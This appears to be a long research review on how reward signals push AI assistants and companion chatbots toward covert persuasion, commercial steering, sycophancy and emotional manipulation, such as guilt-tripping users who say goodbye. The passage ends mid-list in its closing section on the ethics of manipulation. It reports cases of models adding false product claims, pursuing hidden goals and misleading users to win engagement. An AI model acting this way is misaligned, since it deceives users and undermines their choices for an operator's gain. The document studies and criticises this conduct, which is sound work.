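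Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21 points.

The assistant had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this only partly explains the small effect. Among users who did encounter the subject, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is a much weaker argument than a debate, and it typically contained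 54 words on the subject instead of 212.

Users also rated the covert assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages during the experiment. Velez and colleagues then took messages from the covert group, generated openly persuasive replies to them, and scored both kinds of reply with a public reward model that predicts what users prefer. The covert replies scored clearly higher. A company that also rewards its assistant for user approval would therefore have some reason not to let it argue openly about politics.

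This experiment is good evidence that large effects in surveys don't translate directly into large effects on the public. It is weaker evidence about what a determined company could do. It covered one issue, and the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, without training it to persuade. They also told it to mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation. Rewarding a system for changing opinions over eight weeks would encourage it to create more opportunities to raise the subject, and it might learn to do so in ways that users didn't notice.

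## Assistants that steer purchases and money decisions

A shop can reward a chatbot for persuasion more easily than a political campaign can, because the shop's own records show who bought. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model trains on this kind of success. The title is their term for competitive success gained by sacrificing honesty or safety.

### Training a model to win customers, votes and likes

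El and Zou used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing sales pitches for it. GPT-4o mini then played 20 shoppers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and picked one. The researchers trained the model to write more like the pitch that most shoppers chose. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' comments. The election task used candidates' biographies and campaign statements in the same way, and the social media task used news articles and posts. In every task, the researchers instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

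Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. In the results below, which are for text feedback, a gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of these contests.

| Task and model | Gain | Share of messages with harmful content, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
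| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%, populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%, populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%, unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%, unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

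Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, the description of a watch case didn't mention its material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After training with text feedback, the model added the claim that the case was "soft and flexible silicone".

Some of these rises are shaky. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. The "disinformation" measure is also narrow, because it covers only numbers that the source doesn't contain. It included a post that gave 80 deaths when the article said at least 78, but excluded false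 claims without numbers.

A simulated audience is cheap enough to train on and shows which way a reward pushes a model, but it is a poor guide to how far real customers would push it. El and Zou's shoppers included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The gains remained after the researchers replaced these characters with plain profiles of age, sex, education, income and place. Misrepresentation by Llama with text feedback rose more clearly, from 2.4% to 3.6%, and was higher in all three rounds of grading. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

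El and Zou also had 38 real people compare pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated shoppers did. So the pitches do appeal to people, though this check doesn't show that the false ones appealed more. It also doesn't test how buyers react when the watch case arrives and isn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can look up claims and penalise false ones, which might restrain a model trained on their behaviour.

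### A hidden goal in the conversation

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss decisions with an assistant based on GPT-4o. About half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each of their three scenarios offered one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and a cheap one with an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

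The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had instructions that gave it a hidden goal, awarding 100 points if the user came to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal plus a list of eleven tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt trips.

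| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The first and third rows include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so the neutral assistant's 28.3% overstates the damage it did.

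The list of tactics had no significant effect on people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to sway people, which is worrying because anyone can write one into a prompt. But even the assistant without the list had the user's personality traits and instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. With about 38 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the tactics.

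Most people didn't seem to suspect anything. Among those who considered purchases, 87% found the assistant with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. When asked for general impressions, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and 29% did so if the assistant also had the tactics. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be less careful with imaginary money.

### Choosing a book

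In early 2026, for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, researchers at Princeton asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The system randomly chose a fifth of the books it displayed to count as sponsored, usually without telling participants. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

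| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People named the books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of correct answers, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the model was told to persuade, and 14.6% when it was also told to hide that it was doing so.

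Chat made little difference until the researchers set the model up to sell. The warning and labels then reduced its influence by less than six points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps people saw that a book was sponsored without realising that the description was part of the advertising.

The models rarely made things up. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and added caveats when describing its rivals. Those caveats were the strongest predictor that someone would choose the sponsored book, followed by dull descriptions of the rivals. Both predicted that choice better than praise did. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that checking an assistant's claims for accuracy would miss most of the steering.

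Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price if the operator gently encouraged it. A later paper, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), reports that users can prevent this in twelve models with a roughly thirty-token request for a table. The table probably helps because it gives each option the same space and puts the prices side by side.

People also seem better at spotting a sales motive when they can compare replies, but a shopper normally sees only one. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people a manipulative reply next to a neutral one. The participants readily flagged commercial agendas but often accepted flattery and politeness as normal help.

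The book trial doesn't show that anyone got a worse book, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. The researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers take this to suggest that the persuaded readers really wanted their choice. But most people preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so many may not have cared much which one they picked, and people who are nearly indifferent are easier to steer. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book dropped by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 in the search group.

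Participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues moved to worse options, but they had nothing at stake. The book trial involved a real choice, though between options of similar quality. Neither study shows that an assistant can persuade people to spend a lot of their own money badly.

### What a commission rewards

In this invented example, a student asks an assistant which laptop to buy for writing essays. A basic laptop costs $500 and is worth $650 to her, meaning she would pay up to $650 if she knew everything about it. A powerful one costs $900 but is worth only $800 to her, because she would never use most of its power. The operator earns a commission of $10 on the basic laptop and $60 on the powerful one.

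Let $p$ be the chance that she buys the laptop the assistant recommends, $c$ the commission, $v$ its value to her and $m$ its price. The two rewards are

$$R_{\text{sales}} = p\,c \qquad\qquad R_{\text{advice}} = p\,(v - m)$$

| Reply | Chance she buys | Reward for sales | Reward for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the basic laptop and explains why | 60% | $6 | **$90** |
| Recommends the powerful one but says she won't need the extra power | 5% | $3 | −$5 |
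| Recommends the powerful one and calls the basic one "fine if you never do much with it" | 25% | **$15** | −$25 |

The second reply doesn't earn the most, despite the higher commission, because recommending the powerful laptop pays only if more than 10% of students like her would buy it, and few will if the assistant is candid. The third reply raises that share above 10% with one discouraging remark about the alternative, much like the caveats in the book trial. Training on commissions would make such remarks more common.

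If both laptops earned the operator a $10 commission, the first reply would score highest under either reward, so equal commissions remove this particular conflict. Letting her return the laptop is less effective, because even if the operator loses its commission on every return, the third reply still earns more than the first unless over 60% of buyers send the laptop back.

The assistant could also reply that a new $40 battery would fix her old laptop. This might be the best advice, but it earns no commission on either product. An operator that wanted to reward good advice would also have to estimate $v$, because the logs record only $c$ for each sale.

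### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads next to ChatGPT's answers for US adults with free accounts or the low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are labelled and visually separate, and they don't appear near topics such as health or politics. The system matches them to the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. Sam Altman promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

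ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it reaches 89 countries and was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. One language model reads the chat and nominates ads, while a separate system writes the reply. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the ad system interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions.

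Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their official positions as of May. Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results. Microsoft also sells ads and keeps them separate from the response. Perplexity lets users buy products directly in its app. Anthropic says that Claude will stay ad-free and that advertisers will not influence its responses.

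The book trial gives OpenAI's approach some support. Putting sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, hardly changed what people chose, and an ad below an independent answer should be closer to that than to a model instructed to persuade. But the Princeton researchers argue that labels are far from enough once the persuasion is part of the conversation. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, which OpenAI says it does, and having independent auditors check a system's instructions and behaviour.

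Without such audits, users would struggle to tell whether a company was keeping its promise. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but trust is weak evidence that the answers are independent. People in the book trial were more satisfied with chat than with search, even when the model was secretly selling to them. Tests of answer quality might not reveal much either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of ads woven into chatbot replies, found that the ads lowered performance by only about 2% on some benchmarks. Outside researchers can study the ads themselves, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) analyses who sees them on a large scale. Checking the answers would require comparing what ChatGPT recommends with and without money at stake.

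Advertising could also affect an assistant's answers without any advertiser paying to change them. Longer conversations leave more room for ads, and conversations about shopping attract more relevant ads. If a company counted ad revenue in the A/B tests that decide which model to release, it would favour models that produce longer conversations and more conversations about shopping, even if the ad system were entirely separate from the model.

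In September 2026 OpenAI began testing an ad format that again puts selling inside the conversation. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that clicking on an ad can now open a chat with an agent sponsored by a business. Unlike participants in the book trial, these users have at least chosen to talk to a seller. But the sponsor has a strong incentive to reward its agent for sales, and a promise about ChatGPT's own answers may not cover what that agent writes.

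## Companion chatbots and the steering of emotions

Users' feelings are harder to record than sales, but evoking them is the main thing a companion chatbot offers, so its developers have an obvious reason to reward it for doing so. Researchers tried this years before the current generation of models.

### Rewarding laughter and good cheer

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) let people chat online with more than 40 small dialogue models, then scored each reply by how the person responded. The score rose with positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". It also included points for asking questions and staying close to the user's meaning.

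Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote more normally and became polite, supportive and cheerful.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the work with about 45,000 pairs of messages. They estimated sentiment with a network that predicts which emoji would go with a message. They kept only the signals that were stronger after replies users had voted up, which ruled out conversation length. In the final reward, the user's sentiment and laughter each had a weight of 10%. The rest went to the chatbot's behaviour, such as not repeating itself, and to the similarity of its messages to the user's.

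Eighty people then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The two main versions trained with the drift penalty drew more positive reactions than the original model but received lower total ratings, 12.2 and 11.3 against 16.0. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the trained chatbots had settled on a narrow range of remarks that earned high rewards, which made them repetitive.

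People therefore sounded happier while talking to chatbots they thought were worse. This may be because people often answer compliments warmly, or type "haha", out of politeness. The reward measured only how people sounded during the chat, not whether they felt better the next day or had any reason to be cheerful. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that their signals probably didn't capture everything that makes a conversation good.

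### A simulated user's mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a project at Tencent, used simulated people whose feelings a program could read directly. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model playing the user works out how that person would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward depends on the score $e_T$ at the end:

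$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and told it to improve a friend's mood or become closer to that friend. Its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's performance in mathematics barely declined.

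DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned what that simulator responds well to. The model scored 59.6 when the researchers tested it with more reserved simulated users.

During training, the model used more praise and much more of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. They describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They have some evidence for this, because the little advice the model gave went from lowering the user's mood to raising it, which suggests better timing. Many people do want someone to listen before offering solutions, but the reward does not measure whether the problem was solved or whether the user was causing it.

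### Comforting people who are in the wrong

The second omission turned out to matter. About a quarter of RLVER's simulated people (24.6%) secretly hope that the model will call them blameless. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, changed this share, trained the same Qwen model again, and tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault.

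The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. After training without validation-seekers, the share was 34% to 36%. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

The model could have lost its ability to recognise fault, or it could have become more lenient with everyone. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with signal-detection theory. If $H$ is the share of blameless posters the model clears and $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it clears, then

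$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Discrimination, $d'$, is how well the model separates the two groups, and the criterion, $c$, is how strict it is with both. The original model cleared 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, so $d'$ was about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. Lowering $c$ to −0.28 without changing $d'$ would raise these shares to about 73% and 47%. The measured changes followed this pattern. As the share of validation-seekers rose, $c$ fell, while $d'$ stayed level or rose slightly.

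Asking for honesty made little difference. The share of at-fault posters the model cleared of blame rose by about 13 points when they didn't ask for honesty, and by about 11 when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong.

Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit only the gameable users, but their model could see notes about each person. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they told the model each user's goal during training. The model then judged nearly all validation-seekers to be blameless, even those at fault, and became stricter with other people. Training on rewards from a mixed group of users can therefore make a model more lenient with everyone if it can't tell them apart, or with only some of them if it can.

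Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change. The evidence comes from simulated users and a small model, but a similar pattern appeared in five of six usable public models trained for empathy. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, these five models told more of them that they were not at fault than their starting models did. This comparison is only observational, because the models also differed from their starting versions in other ways.

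### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most of the companies behind them have a reason to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of logs, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

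The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted them by hand. By their definition, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies were emotionally manipulative, as were 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

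De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4. Each person then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

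| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| Guilt: "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out: "one more thing" | 16% | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
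| Grabbing the user's arm (in role-play) | 13% | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, refers to messages, and people who got a neutral farewell hardly sent any. The strongest tactic kept people for about 80 extra seconds. That is little for one person on one evening, but a company with millions of users would notice it.

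Appeals to fear of missing out kept people in the conversation longest, yet did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. This tactic closely resembles the question about the sister, which won under the length reward in the invented 1 a.m. conversation. An operator that rewarded further messages would tend to end up with a chatbot that uses this tactic, and would receive few complaints about it.

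### Staying without enjoying it

To test whether people stayed longer because they were enjoying themselves, De Freitas and colleagues ran a further experiment that asked 1,160 participants how they had felt right after the reply. Curiosity was about 68 on a 100-point scale with the "one more thing" reply, compared with about 51 with the other reply, while enjoyment was about 57 with either. Curiosity statistically explained part of the extra time and messages, and enjoyment explained none. The tactic worked about as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

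The more forceful replies worked partly by making people angry, which led them to write more messages but not to spend more time chatting. Some told the chatbot off and then left. Guilt did not explain the effect, but people had met the companion only 15 minutes earlier and may have felt little guilt towards it.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One offered to come back after eight in the evening.

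The experiments assigned replies at random, so they firmly establish that the replies caused people to stay longer. They are weaker evidence about why, because the researchers did not randomly assign curiosity or anger, and participants rated their feelings only after any extra conversation was over. The "one more thing" reply also leaves a sentence unfinished, so people have to write back to hear the rest. Still, the flat enjoyment scores make it hard to argue that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves more.

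### Where the farewell tactics come from

The tactics may come from deliberate design, from the prompts that define a character, or from training. De Freitas and colleagues recorded the apps' messages but couldn't see the instructions or rewards behind them, so they couldn't determine whether training for engagement produced the replies.

The behaviour may also have other sources. Users write the characters themselves on several of these apps, and some may have wanted a jealous partner. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. Chai's result weakens the simplest version of the training explanation. The company had openly trained reward models to get another message from the user, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, though its models may have changed since 2023.

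Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their view that an app's purpose influences its behaviour, but Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, and a single example can't show which difference mattered. A company could test the effect of training by sending its model the same goodbyes before and after each stage, with the character prompt held constant, but outsiders usually can't run that test.

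### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues looked for effects over a longer period. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants received $100 for finishing, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

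Because participants were randomly assigned, differences between these groups are evidence of cause and effect. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, they ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. All these effects were small. Holding usage constant also makes them a little harder to interpret, because the type of chatbot itself changed how long people talked.

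The study's best-known result is only a correlation. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between them at the start. The chatbot may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to it more.

Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as possible explanations.

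### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested more directly what happens when a model tries to befriend people. They used Llama 3.1 70B and found a direction $v$ in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, through humour, claims of feelings and signs of personal interest. They then added some amount of it to the model's internal state $h$:

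$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the model is very warm, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. $\lambda$ works like the dose in a drug trial, and users can't easily override it through conversation. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at $\lambda = 0.28$.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses and had them chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people talked to the AI only once and answered questions a month later.

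In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used to train models overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

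Attachment followed a different course. Averaged over the month, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models. This sadness grew mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the AI understood them declined in every group, and faster with the warmer models. The relationship-seeking models also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also study in addiction. Most of these effects were strongest at moderate warmth, because the warmest model put some people off.

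These results are causal, and they are the best evidence so far that making a chatbot friendlier increases attachment. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health, so a company could raise attachment without making its users any better off. The lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm, though, and a 6-point increase in sadness is far from addiction.

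### Confiding in a companion

These trials paid people to chat, so they can't show what happens to people who choose a companion themselves. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August, studied users of Character.AI. The researchers, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, asked users whether they mainly used it for productivity, entertainment or a social relationship, and also analysed conversations.

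People with few social connections who turned to companion chatbots for emotional support reported lower well-being, as did those who confided more in the chatbot. Confiding usually has the opposite effect in human relationships (Stanford University, 2026). Two of the researchers suggested that a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to a painful disclosure. One called such companionship a "social snack", which satisfies people briefly without meeting their needs.

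The Stanford study linking AI companions to loneliness measured correlations, as *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* points out, so it does not show that the companions cause loneliness. Someone going through a divorce, for example, may be unhappy and have a lot to confide with or without a chatbot. Headlines such as Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) and PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) nevertheless suggest that the companions are to blame.

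Following the same people over time helps somewhat. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a twelve-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for companionship may then have made them lonelier. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research led by Aalto University that covered two years and found short-term comfort alongside signs of later harm to well-being and relationships. Neither study randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot, so something else in their lives could still explain the changes.

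### What people gain from companions

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which De Freitas also led. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In another, people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4: a companion, a general assistant without emotional replies, or a limited one that could help only with unit conversion, arithmetic and grammar. The researchers attribute much of the companion's benefit to people feeling heard.

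These experiments also test causal effects, and they don't necessarily contradict Kirk and colleagues. A chat may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a month later. Brief relief can still be valuable, like the relief of a friend's phone call. Kirk's trial also recruited a cross-section of UK adults, many of whom may not have been lonely, so it could have missed a benefit for those who were.

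Survey evidence doesn't support a simple link between heavy use and loneliness either. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness among active users of companion chatbots. It did find an indirect link through problematic use, which was especially common in two groups, labelled "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users".

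Many users value these conversations highly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about its sycophancy or related behaviour. Some users valued having a place to explore ideas without judgement. But another user saw people drifting away from their friends because ChatGPT kept telling them those friends were the problem.

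Limiting what a companion chatbot does can also hurt people. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions resembling grief.

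## When such influence counts as manipulation and what it does to autonomy

De Freitas and colleagues studied how commercial companion chatbots reply to goodbyes and classed more than a third of the replies as manipulative. But someone who reads "one more thing" after saying goodbye can see that the chatbot is trying to keep them talking, and some philosophers deny that influence this open is manipulation. The label matters because most people accept persuasion as part of life but resent manipulation.

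### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes kinds of influence with the example of a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late. She could argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so the team would earn more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, because the team can weigh her reasons and say no. Threatening to fire them would be coercion, because it would leave them only one acceptable option. Coerced people know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in.

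If the dealer has no authority to fire anyone, her threat is also deception, because it works by causing a false belief. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, but manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

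A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any or changing their cost much, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. In the book trial, listing sponsored books first was a weak nudge. The persuading models also attached caveats to rival books, which comes closer to manipulation.

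Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for Google DeepMind's tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, though "deliberately" is hard to apply to a trained model.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which manipulators usually exert by exploiting weaknesses. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of this person, that is temptation but not manipulation, because the drinker can see what the friends are doing and decide accordingly. If other friends secretly try to put the drinker off by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, that is manipulation, even though it leads to a better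 decision.

Nobody knows all the causes of their own choices, so defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves open what must be hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that manipulation undermines assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a packet rightly assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to print it, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the same picture would be manipulative. Similarly, users may assume that a companion chatbot asks about their sister because of what they have just said, when the system chose the question because it was likely to prompt another message.

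Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as levers with ideal settings, and manipulation as trying to move someone's levers away from those settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

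In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He tells her nothing false, and she already knows what he wants, but he is trying to get her to give his wishes more weight than she should. Open sulking can therefore count as manipulation on Noggle's account, but not on Susser and colleagues' account.

On Noggle's account, the same method can be manipulative or innocent, depending on whether the speaker is trying to move the listener away from or toward the speaker's own ideals for how to think and feel. Describing starving children vividly isn't manipulative if the speaker thinks the listener is giving their suffering too little weight. A sincere racist who stirs up fear isn't manipulating anyone either, though Noggle thinks he may be doing something worse. Because the account depends on the speaker's ideals, it is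 hard to apply to a language model, which may have no view of what its user ought to feel.

Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that "manipulation is careless influence", which can be open or hidden. On this view, manipulators disregard whether their method reveals any reason for the other person to do, think or feel what they want. This description fits an engagement reward well. Chai's simplest reward model gives the same score to a reply that offers the user a good reason to continue and one that breaks off mid-sentence, if both are equally likely to draw an answer.

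The account may cover too much, however. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Noggle notes that dressing up for a date or an interview influences people without giving them much of a reason, yet few would call it manipulation. Someone choosing an interview suit probably isn't thinking about whether it reveals reasons.

### Can a reward produce manipulation that nobody chose?

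The central argument about engagement and persuasion rewards has four premises:

1. Training or selection for engagement or persuasion favours whatever replies raise the reward.
2. Some of those replies work by bypassing or exploiting people's reasoning.
3. Nothing else in the system reliably removes them.
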